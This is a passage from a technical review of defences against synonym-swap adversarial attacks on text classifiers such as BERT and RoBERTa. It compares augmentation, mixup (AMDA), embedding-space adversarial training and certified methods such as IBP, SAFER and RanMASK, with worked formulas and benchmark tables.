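Yoo and Qi attribute the loss of clean accuracy to swaps that changed a text's meaning and so left the rewrite with the wrong label. They suspect that such swaps also explain why RoBERTa resisted A2T better than BERT did but looked more vulnerable to A2T-MLM, which fooled an ordinary RoBERTa on 81.5% of IMDB reviews. RoBERTa is generally the more accurate model, so when a swap does turn a favourable review into a hostile one, RoBERTa is more likely to classify it as hostile, and the test counts that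 correct answer as an error. This explanation is plausible and agrees with people's judgments of BAE's rewrites, but Yoo and Qi did not have anyone check the labels.

### Augmentation without an attacker

Any method that adds training texts might make a model a little more robust, so adversarial training should be compared with ordinary augmentation, which rewrites texts without checking whether the results fool the model. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between augmentation for more varied data and ADA, which looks for difficult examples. A common ordinary method is back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back, changing the wording but mostly keeping the meaning. Such methods mainly help when datasets are small. In a test on emotion labels, *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) found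 that texts newly written by a language model worked slightly better than simpler methods only with 1,000 training examples or fewer.

Yoo and Qi trained models on back-translations through German and on texts from SSMBA, a method that blanks out words and has a language model fill them in. They added about as many new texts as A2T does. The table gives the success rate of the A2T attack against BERT.

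| Training | IMDB | Movie Reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| Back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
| SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
| A2T-MLM | 34.5% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |

Training on the attack itself is clearly best. Training on a different attack, A2T-MLM, is not much better than ordinary augmentation, and on IMDB it is slightly worse. However, Yoo and Qi report only A2T and A2T-MLM attacks on the models with ordinary augmentation, so their results don't show how much of A2T's protection against TextFooler or PSO would have come from extra texts of any kind.

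*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* describes an extra round of training before fine-tuning, in which BERT learns, without labels, to give a text and its rewrite similar vectors. On IMDB, TextFooler fooled an ordinary BERT 99.0% of the time. The extra round lowered this to 96.6% when the rewrites were back-translations and to 87.8% when they came from an attack that chose its swaps to push the two vectors apart, even though that attack was not TextFooler. Full adversarial training, which uses labels and creates new examples for every small batch of texts, lowered the figure to 75.3% on IMDB. On news articles, it cut TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1% with no loss of clean accuracy.

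Training on paraphrases has also done little for newer models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of training for models that rank search results or score chatbots' answers. Training the models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase improved robustness so little that the researchers left it out when they combined the other methods.

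### How many examples to add

Yoo and Qi trained BERT on IMDB with different numbers of adversarial examples per epoch, from none to as many as there were training texts. The model was most robust when the number of adversarial examples was 20% of the number of training texts. Above 20%, the exact number made little difference.

The procedure may partly explain this finding, because A2T skips the texts on which its attack fails. The attack succeeds against an ordinary BERT on 42.9% of IMDB test reviews. If the rate on training reviews is similar, attacking all 20,000 of them yields about 8,600 examples, even if the defender asks for more. Against a model already trained with A2T, the attack's success rate is 12.7%, which would yield about 2,500 examples, fewer than the 4,000 that the 20% setting requires. The higher settings may therefore have produced nearly the same training sets.

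In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), Turbal, Mazur and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data. They conclude that this made the model more robust, but their results for the A2T attack are mixed. With the adversarial examples, the attack's success rate just after training on each task fell from 34.3% to 30.4% for political bias and from 30.5% to 29.6% for gender bias, but rose from 30.6% to 33.9% for hate speech. Clean accuracy fell slightly on all three tasks.

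In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) varied the share of adversarial examples in the training data from 10% to 50%. They tested two models on questions about passages with a misleading sentence added, which is a different attack from a synonym swap. The smaller model answered 54.0% of these questions correctly when trained without adversarial examples. Its accuracy rose to 64.8% with a 10% share and 66.6% with 20%, then fell to 50.9% with 30% and 45.6% with 50%.

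Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute the drop to the model's small size. But they had only 1,779 adversarial examples for training, so a larger share probably meant fewer ordinary ones. If they used all 1,779, a 20% share would mean about 7,100 ordinary questions and a 50% share only 1,779. Accuracy on unaltered questions also fell, from 62.9% at 20% to 44.9% at 50%, as expected if the model had too little data. The larger model, with 110 million parameters, improved on both altered and unaltered questions at 20%, the only share they report for it.

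In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker puts the same short phrase in front of every review. Before any defence, the classifier got 3.0% of the attacked reviews right. After 20 rounds of attack and retraining, it got 21.0% right when 40% of the training reviews carried such phrases, 23.1% at 60%, 15.7% at 80% and 17.1% at 100%. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that larger shares help, but accuracy was highest at 60%. Accuracy also varied considerably from round to round, and after 100 rounds the 60% and 100% settings both reached 32.9%. Leaving the unaltered reviews out of the retraining gave the best result, 48.8%, which seems to conflict with the collapse that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported at 30%.

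The quality of the examples can also change as their number grows. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) used a language model to generate imitations of real adversarial examples. Robustness improved with up to 50 imitations per real example and then declined. The paper suggests that wrong labels became more common, or that the model being trained fitted the generator's peculiarities.

A small number of adversarial examples can be enough if defenders keep making new ones as the model changes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made 200 new examples per round against the current model and added them to a pool that kept the old ones. They then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, after 1,000 attacked examples in all.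 Morris and colleagues had found no measurable gain from seven times as many examples made once. However, the attacks Howe and McKenzie used append strings of mostly meaningless tokens and don't change the original words, so the figures may not carry over to synonym swaps.

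## Mixing training examples in embedding space

To make each adversarial example, the defender has to run an attack, which can take hundreds of runs of the model. Mixup makes extra training points with a little arithmetic. It takes two examples the defender already has and averages their vectors and their labels.

Two texts can be mixed by averaging their tokens' embeddings, but not by averaging the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary list, which are arbitrary. If "delightful" were number 4,000 and "dreary" number 6,000, number 5,000 might be "tractor". An embedding is a list of, for example, 768 numbers, so the average of two embeddings is another list of 768 numbers. The model's layers can process this list like any other embedding, even though it doesn't belong to any token in the vocabulary.

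### The formulas

Mixup draws two training examples at random, picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and computes

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors of the two examples. The labels y_i and y_j are lists with a 1 for the correct category and a 0 for every other.

Suppose a positive review has the vector (2, −1, 4) and the label (1, 0), and a negative one has the vector (−3, 4, −1) and the label (0, 1). With λ = 0.7, the first number of the mixed vector is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5. The whole vector is (0.5, 0.5, 2.5), and the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3), or 70% positive.

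The model then learns to give this point a probability of 0.7 for positive. A common loss for the purpose is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the mixed label:

KL = Σ ỹ log(ỹ / p)

The sum is over the categories. The loss is 0 if the model answers 0.7 but rises to 0.78 if it answers 0.99, so training discourages confident answers at points between the two categories.

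The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. With α = 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A small α such as 0.2 puts most values near 0 or 1, so most mixed points are nearly copies of one example. As α approaches 0, mixup turns into ordinary training. A large α such as 8 keeps λ close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

### From images to sentences

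In *mixup* (2017), Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced the technique for images, where the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. They wanted models to change their answers gradually between training examples instead of memorising each one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, mixup cut one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%. Mixing only images of the same category helped much less. Mixup also made wrong labels harder to memorise. When 20% of the training labels were random, the error at the end of training was 16.6% without mixup and 6.4% with it.

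The results against attacks were less consistent. An attack that changes every pixel slightly in a single step caused an ordinary model to misclassify 90.7% of images and a mixup model 75.2%. A stronger attack that took ten smaller steps raised the error rates to 99.9% and 99.6%. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues made the ten-step images against a different model, the error rates were 57.3% for an ordinary model and 40.9% for the mixup model. Mixup therefore reduced errors in a static evaluation, but barely helped when the same attack targeted the model itself.

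Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, applied mixup to text in two ways. Their wordMixup pads the shorter sentence with zeros and averages the embeddings of words in the same position. Their senMixup first turns each sentence into a single vector and averages those. They tested both methods on older types of neural network, with α = 1, and did not test them against attacks. On a set of film reviews, wordMixup raised one network's accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0%. On SST-2 the same network gained less than a point, and it lost about three points when its word embeddings stayed fixed during training.

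*MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) adapted mixup to BERT with a method called TMix. TMix runs two texts separately through the model up to a chosen layer, averages their hidden representations token by token, and sends the result through the remaining layers. With ten labelled news articles per category, BERT's accuracy was 69.5% without mixing, 69.3% with mixing in the word embeddings or the first two layers, and 74.1% with mixing in layer 7, 9 or 12, picked at random for each batch. Chen, Yang and Yang chose those three layers because earlier research suggested that they hold information about both grammar and meaning. For images, however, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had found that mixing in the early layers worked best.

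TMix helped mainly when labels were scarce. With 2,500 labelled articles per category, it raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.0%. *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for BERT with mixed sentence vectors. Mixup raised accuracy on news articles from 70.1% to 76.4% with one example per category, but lowered it from 90.0% to 89.0% with the full training set of 5,000. A defender with plenty of labelled data therefore has little reason to use mixup unless it makes the model more robust.

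### How AMDA combines mixup with adversarial examples

Si and colleagues designed AMDA to make up for the small number of adversarial examples in an ADA set. It works as follows:

1. Use ADA to enlarge the training set, attacking some or all of the training texts.
2. Draw random pairs from this enlarged set. A pair may consist of two unaltered texts, two adversarial examples, or one of each.
3. Run both texts through the model up to layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random, and mix their hidden representations there.
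4. Train on the unmixed examples and the mixed ones together.

Step 3 has two versions. AMDA-TMix mixes the vectors of every token, as MixText does, while AMDA-SMix mixes only the vector of the opening marker.

The total loss is a sum:

L = Σ CE(f(x), y) + Σ KL(f(x̃), ỹ)

The first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy (CE) fine-tuning loss on all examples in the ADA set, and the second is the KL loss on the mixed points. Training therefore still includes each adversarial example unmixed, with its full label.

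Most of AMDA's computation goes into the attacks in step 1. Si and colleagues attacked between 25% and 100% of the training texts on SST-2 but only 5% to 20% on IMDB, whose long reviews take much more time to attack. Attacking a larger share of the texts did not reliably make the models more robust, and no single value of α worked best on every dataset.

### What AMDA achieved

The table gives the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly under a fresh attack. The TMix and SMix rows show mixup without adversarial examples.

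| Model and training | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 14.83 | 2.97 | 24.18 | 1.64 |
| BERT, ADA | 27.18 | 9.01 | 25.82 | 3.07 |
| BERT, TMix | 21.20 | 3.51 | 43.24 | 0.00 |
| BERT, SMix | 22.52 | 4.61 | 31.97 | 2.66 |
| BERT, AMDA-TMix | 38.82 | 13.23 | 51.02 | 4.51 |
| BERT, AMDA-SMix | 31.52 | 17.35 | 60.86 | 17.42 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 28.39 | 5.44 | 28.07 | 6.35 |
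| RoBERTa, ADA | 25.26 | 9.67 | 24.80 | 12.50 |
| RoBERTa, TMix | 30.04 | 11.04 | 44.06 | 21.11 |
| RoBERTa, SMix | 31.52 | 8.29 | 41.39 | 22.34 |
| RoBERTa, AMDA-TMix | 36.74 | 13.78 | 50.41 | 51.84 |
| RoBERTa, AMDA-SMix | 41.85 | 16.80 | 55.12 | 49.18 |

Both versions of AMDA beat ADA in every column, but by very different amounts. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 6.35% with ordinary training, 12.50% with ADA and 51.84% with AMDA-TMix. BERT trained with AMDA-TMix scored only 4.51% on the same test, and Si and colleagues do not explain the difference. On SST-2, every model classified fewer than 18% of the sentences correctly under TextFooler.

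The IMDB figures come from 488 test reviews, because attacking all 25,000 would have taken too long. RoBERTa's 51.84% is 253 correct reviews, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so its gain is far too large to be explained by which reviews were sampled. BERT's 4.51% is 22 correct reviews, only seven more than with ADA.

Differences between training runs are a bigger source of doubt. Undefended RoBERTa models that differed only in random seed ranged from 25.48% to 32.13% accuracy under PWWS on SST-2. The drop from 28.39% to 25.26% with ADA alone could therefore easily be chance, but the 41.85% that AMDA-SMix reached is well above that range.

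AMDA had little effect on clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, results across the two datasets ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.0, with an average loss of about 0.3. ADA lost about 0.8 points on average. Si and colleagues suggest that AMDA lost less because mixed points resemble the original data more than adversarial examples do. Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that an ADA set contains rewrites whose correct label has changed, and mixup makes wrong labels harder to memorise, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found for images.

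Accuracy under attack may also understate how much AMDA helps. PWWS can change any number of words. On IMDB, it replaced an average of 37% of the words when attacking an ordinary RoBERTa and 60% when attacking the AMDA-TMix model. Few readers would accept a review with 60% of its words replaced as the same review, so many of the attacks counted as successful probably did not produce true adversarial examples.

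For news articles, adversarial examples improved robustness more than mixing did. RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 25.53% with ordinary training, 26.58% with TMix alone and 22.63% with SMix alone. ADA raised it to 44.61%, and AMDA-TMix to 56.32%. On IMDB, by contrast, mixup alone beat ADA for RoBERTa under both attacks. The benefit of adding mixup to ADA on news may also depend on the model and test settings, since AMDA did no better than ADA for BERT in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

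Si and colleagues also tried making new adversarial examples in every epoch, as adversarial training does, but the results were much worse. On SST-2, the accuracy of RoBERTa trained with AMDA-SMix fell from 41.85% to 28.78% under PWWS, about the same as with no defence. They suspect that the examples from the first epochs were too easy because they were made by attacking a model that had not yet learned the task. A2T avoids this problem by training on unaltered texts for one epoch before the first attack, so the failure is weak evidence against making fresh examples in general.

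### Does mixing cover more of the search space?

Si and colleagues say that AMDA covers "a much larger proportion of the attack search space" than ADA. Since mixed points don't correspond to any text, this claim can only be about regions of embedding space.

Mixup adds many points in embedding space, but each one lies on a straight line between two training examples. An ADA set for SST-2 contains at most 13,840 examples, which gives at most about 96 million such lines. Lines have no volume, so even this many fill none of the 768-dimensional space.

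The lines also mostly lead in the wrong directions. An attacker starts from one review and swaps words to reach nearby rewrites. A mixed point usually lies between two unrelated reviews, so even when λ is close to 1, the small step away from the first review is towards the second rather than towards a synonym swap. The useful exception is a review paired with its own adversarial rewrite, since both have the same label and the line between them crosses the region that the attacker explores. When pairs are drawn at random from nearly 14,000 examples, a given review is paired with its own rewrite about once in 14,000 draws.

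Much of the space between examples may also be empty. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the distance from an image classifier's mixed points to real examples of categories not in the mix. The average distance was almost the same for five mixing methods. The paper suggests this is because real data take up a tiny fraction of the space, so most mixed points fall in the gaps between categories.

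To see what mixed vectors look like as text, Kong and colleagues trained an adaptor that translates BERT's sentence vectors into a form that a larger language model can take as input, then had that model generate a sentence for each mixed vector. They mixed "What is the Milky Way?", which asks for a description, with "What year was Mercury discovered?", which asks for a number. At λ = 0.5, the result was "What is the name of this planet?", which asks for neither. Even at λ = 0.9, mixing a question about a US state's motto with one about Elvis Presley's age at death produced a question from a third category, about the motto of the air force.

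Researchers call such a mismatch between the mixed point and its mixed label "manifold intrusion". Kong and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 100 sentences and found that it was common, especially near λ = 0.5. The method probably exaggerates the problem, because a language model writes a fluent sentence for almost any vector, even one that corresponds to no sentence, and because hardly any question could be half about a place and half about a number. Mixed labels suit film reviews better, since a review can be lukewarm.

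*GenLabel* (2022) shows with a small example how intrusion can do damage. Two points of one category lie at −1 and 1, and a point of another category lies between them at 0. Mixing the two outer points produces new points near 0 that carry the outer category's label. The best boundary between the categories then moves from 1/2 to 7/16, closer to the middle point, so a smaller change can push that point across it.

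AMDA's tests don't settle how well its extra training points protect against unfamiliar rewrites, because Si and colleagues attacked each AMDA model with the same method, PWWS or TextFooler, that had generated its adversarial training examples. The results for mixup alone are more informative, since those models had seen no adversarial examples. They show that mixup can protect against attacks not used in training, but not reliably. On IMDB, TMix alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 28.07% to 44.06% under PWWS and from 6.35% to 21.11% under TextFooler. It helped BERT just as much under PWWS, but under TextFooler the BERT model got every review wrong.

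### Why mixup may help anyway

Mixup could make a model more robust without covering the rewrites, by making its scores smoother. The formula for a mixed input can be rearranged as

λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j = x_i + (1 − λ)(x_j − x_i)

which is the first example moved a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards the second. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) uses a related idea to show that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on slightly altered examples with random noise added to their inputs and labels.

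In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) worked out how these movements affect the loss. Let g be the gradient of the model's score at x_i. A step towards x_j changes the score by about (1 − λ) g·(x_j − x_i). They found that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalty terms, one of which grows with the square of this change. Training with mixup therefore tends to make the model's scores change less in the directions of other training examples.

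Flatter scores limit what an attacker can do. If the attacker can move the input vector by a distance of at most η, the loss can rise by about

η|p − y|·‖g‖ + ½η²p(1 − p)‖g‖²

where p is the probability that the model gives to positive, y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Both terms shrink as the gradient shrinks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, for small enough movements, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under the worst possible attack. Reducing the mixup loss therefore puts a ceiling on the damage that a small attack can do.

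The proof also limits the size of the attacks it covers to a share of the length of the shortest training vector. For each example, that share is the average of 1 − λ, under a slightly adjusted distribution, times R, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the gradient lines up with the example's own vector. With α = 1, the average is a third. In a small test network, the lowest R after training was 0.061, so the limit that holds for every example is only about 2% of the shortest vector's length. Some examples had an R above 0.8, which would raise their limit to more than a quarter of that length.

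A synonym swap replaces a word's whole vector, which may move it much further than the proof covers. AMDA also mixes at layers 7, 9 and 12, so a similar guarantee would apply to changes in the hidden representations at those layers, but nobody knows in advance how large a change a given swap will cause. The proof is also limited to two categories and to simpler networks than BERT, and it assumes that the model already classifies every training example correctly. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expect mixup alone to help mainly against small, single-step attacks, which is consistent with its failure against the ten-step attack on images. PWWS and TextFooler also work in many steps.

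Smoothness can also make a classifier fit the original examples less well. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the error on the original examples, although it proves that mixup succeeds under fairly mild conditions. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a quarter of the examples at x = −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at x = 1. An ordinary classifier can match both proportions exactly with an S-shaped curve. Mixup's labels between the two points follow a straight line, which the S-shaped curve can't match exactly, so training with mixup no longer produces the curve that best fits the original data.

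Zhang, Deng and colleagues left open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would protect against larger, multi-step attacks. AMDA's gains suggest that adding adversarial examples can help, at least when the attacker uses the same method that generated them. But Si and colleagues left the theory of why it works on text to future research.

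## Training on whole regions of embedding space

Most of mixup's points lie between unrelated texts, which an attacker has no reason to use. Other defences train on points in the region around each text, where its synonym-swapped rewrites lie. They run no attack recipe during training, so they don't depend on any one search method. But the defender has to choose the region's size and shape, and that choice is an assumption about what the attacker will do.

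### A small ball around the embeddings

The simplest region is a ball. The defender adds a list of numbers δ to a text's word embeddings X and keeps its length below a radius ε. The training objective is the min-max objective again, with the ball in place of the set of rewrites:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ]

Embeddings are continuous, so a gradient can guide the inner search as it does for images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves δ a fixed distance α that way. If δ has left the ball, PGD moves it back to the surface. Suppose δ starts at (0, 0), the gradient is (3, 4), α is 0.1 and ε is 0.15. The first step gives (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient stays the same, the second gives (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, so PGD shrinks it to (0.09, 0.12). The model then trains on the shifted embeddings.

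Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Every backward pass can also yield a gradient for the model's own parameters with almost no extra computation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages these gradients over all the steps, so the model learns from each point along the path. Its purpose was better accuracy rather than security, and it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4.

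The attacker in Zhu and colleagues' method can shift embeddings in ways that no word swap can, but only within a small ball around the original embeddings. They call it "strictly stronger" than an attacker who edits text, which is true only for changes inside that ball. A swap replaces a word's whole vector, and at a typical radius of 0.01 the ball probably contains no other word. The defender is therefore assuming that resistance to tiny shifts carries over to much larger ones.

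Li and colleagues, who ran the 2021 benchmark of defences, tried larger balls on AG News, a set of news articles. When they raised PGD's radius from 0.01 to 0.1, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 43.6%. A radius of 1 gave 45.2%, the same as having no limit. Even without a limit, t steps of length α can move the perturbation δ only about tα from its starting point, so the number of steps limits the distance instead. Their variant, FreeLB++, drops the limit and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. On AG News, clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and further steps lowered both. Li and colleagues suggest that the most distant points no longer resemble the original text.

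### The space between a word and its synonyms

A ball extends equally in every direction, but a word's synonyms lie in only a few. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, used the convex hull of a word and its synonyms instead. The hull contains every weighted average of their vectors:

v = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₘvₘ, where no β is negative and they add up to 1

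This resembles mixup, but it mixes a word with its synonyms instead of mixing two unrelated texts. The method (DNE) draws random weights, takes gradient steps to increase the loss without leaving the hull, and trains on every point it reaches.

An attacker may replace "perfect" with "spotless" before the text reaches the model, and the hull around "spotless" may overlap only slightly with the hull around "perfect" that the model trained on. Zhou and colleagues therefore add synonyms of synonyms to the training hull, with smaller weights. At test time, DNE also averages the model's predictions over random points around each input word.

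*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced a related defence, ASCC, which searches the hull for the point with the highest loss. Most points in a hull don't correspond to any word, so ASCC steers the search towards real words by penalising the entropy of the weights, −Σβ log β. Evenly spread weights have higher entropy; it is 0.69 for weights of (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.10 for (0.98, 0.02). In one experiment, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

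The shape of the region made a large difference in tests. On IMDB, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one word at a time) scored 0.2% under the PWWS attack after ordinary training, 11.7% after training with a ball, and 77.1% after training with ASCC. But the attack drew its swaps from the same synonym sets that defined the hulls, so ASCC had trained on exactly the region the attack used.

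Hull and ball training can also damage what a language model learned in pretraining. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, found that adversarial fine-tuning moves a model's parameters steadily away from their pretrained values, and moves them further when the defender puts more weight on robustness. Their remedy, RIFT, rewards the model for keeping features that match those of the pretrained model. Compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning, RIFT raised accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 68.3% to 70.1% for BERT and from 63.3% to 66.3% for RoBERTa.

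### Passing bounds through the network

Gradient steps can miss the worst point in a region. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates limits that no point in the region can exceed. Its technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts by finding the lowest and highest value of each number in the vectors for a word and its allowed substitutes. These values define the smallest box that contains all the vectors.

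Suppose three words have these two-number vectors: "perfect" (1.0, 0.2), "spotless" (0.6, 0.5) and "flawless" (0.8, −0.1). The first number, a, then lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the second, b, between −0.1 and 0.5. Let the first layer compute two values:

z₁ = 2a − 3b + 1

z₂ = a + b

The highest possible z₁ combines the highest a with the lowest b, because b has a negative weight. That gives 2 × 1.0 − 3 × (−0.1) + 1 = 3.3. The lowest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.7. In the same way, z₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the final score is s = z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, and a positive score means a favourable review, the bounds on s are

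0.7 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.3 and 3.3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.3

The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the model for this word. Yet the actual scores are all positive, at 1.7 for "perfect", 0.1 for "spotless" and 2.7 for "flawless". The bound is loose because IBP combines the worst values of z₁ and z₂, which none of the three words produces together. Each further layer can loosen the bound more.

Jia and colleagues reduced the slack by training on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the bounds allow. They started with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. The table shows the results on IMDB for a convolutional network (CNN), another older type, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. The genetic attack combines and mutates a population of rewrites.

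| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random rewrites added per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The median review had 10³¹ permitted rewrites, and the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds to compute. But IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and made each epoch take two to four times as long. IBP has also not worked for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to use with BERT.

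### Voting over random rewrites

Randomised smoothing can certify a model of any size because it uses only the model's answers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of an input text, randomly replacing words with related ones, then classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

An attacker's swap has a limited effect on the vote, because "perfect" and "spotless" have many related words in common. Suppose the attacker can swap two words, and that each word shares at least 90% and 95% of its related words, respectively, with any of its synonyms. Swapping both can then change any label's share of the votes by at most

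q = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

The correct label might lose q and its nearest rival might gain q, so the answer is safe if the lead is greater than 2q, or 29 percentage points. With ten words that each overlap by 90%, q is 0.65, and no lead can exceed the required 130 points. SAFER can still certify long reviews because it builds the lists by following chains of synonyms. If a chain contains no more than 100 words, all its words share the same list, so their overlap is 100%.

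SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for BERT. But chains of neighbouring words can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those neighbours to their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER keeps only the 100 closest words from a large group, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that it still connects many unrelated words. The paper also found that clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as SAFER was tuned for more robustness.

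RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced, needs no synonym set. It hides most of the words at random, classifies many masked copies and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed only a few words, most copies show few of them or none. For a text of h words with k left visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one of d changed words is

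Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

An average AG News article has 44 words, so masking 90% leaves about four. With five changed words, Δ is 0.39. The answer is safe if

p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the share of masked copies of the original that get the correct label, and β is the same share among copies that show at least one of the positions the attacker changes. The cautious choice is β = 1, which requires p to be above 89%. Zeng and colleagues use β ≈ p, which lowers the requirement to 83%. They tested this approximation with randomly chosen positions, whereas an attacker picks positions deliberately, so the lower figure is not strictly a guarantee. With seven changed words, even p = 1 is not enough under either choice.

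RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News articles against any changes to five words, including typos, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences against any changes to two. Masking more words gives stronger certificates but leaves less text for the model to use. In tests reported in *MaskPure* (2024), masking 40% of the words gave 96.2% clean accuracy on AG News and a median certificate of one word. Masking 90% lowered the accuracy to 91.1% and raised the median certificate to five words.

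### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that no rewrite of a particular text within a stated set will change a particular model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, so no attack that stays within the set can reduce accuracy below it. Accuracy under a particular attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more errors. The CNN trained with IBP had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy under attack of 75.0%, so a better search using the same substitutes could lower its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

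An IBP or SAFER certificate does not cover typos or even one word from outside the synonym set. RanMASK's certificate covers both, up to a limit on the number of changed words. It does not cover inserted or deleted words, because it compares the two texts position by position. This also excludes TextBugger's trick of adding a space inside a word, which turns one word into two. Certificates from smoothing are also based on a random sample of copies, so they have a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can set at, for example, 1%.

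A valid certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every permitted rewrite, not that the answer is right for each one. If the permitted set contains a swap that turns praise into criticism, the model is guaranteed to keep its original answer, which is now wrong.

### The 2021 benchmark

Most of these defences had done well in tests that used the defender's own synonym set, and the limits on the attacker differed from paper to paper. Li and colleagues therefore tested most of them, but not IBP, on BERT under the same rules. An attacker could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review. The altered text needed a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, and the attacker's total queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

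Defenders could not see the attacker's synonym set. The attackers took their synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, while defenders who needed a list had to build one from ordinary GloVe embeddings, which are worse at separating synonyms from antonyms. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for AG News and then for IMDB. Accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 test texts per dataset. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are two other methods that train with small shifts to the embeddings, and the benchmark lists AMDA as MixADA.

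| Defence | What the defender fixes in advance | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5 / 92.1 | 19.1 / 10.3 | 23.5 / 5.3 | 27.2 / 5.8 |
| ADA | Attack recipe | 94.4 / 91.9 | 38.6 / 19.0 | 43.3 / 16.1 | 42.9 / 7.4 |
| AMDA | Attack recipe | 94.3 / 91.9 | 37.5 / 19.0 | 36.4 / 11.5 | 39.1 / 7.6 |
| PGD | Radius | 94.7 / 93.2 | 24.8 / 26.0 | 26.7 / 18.9 | 39.4 / 21.0 |
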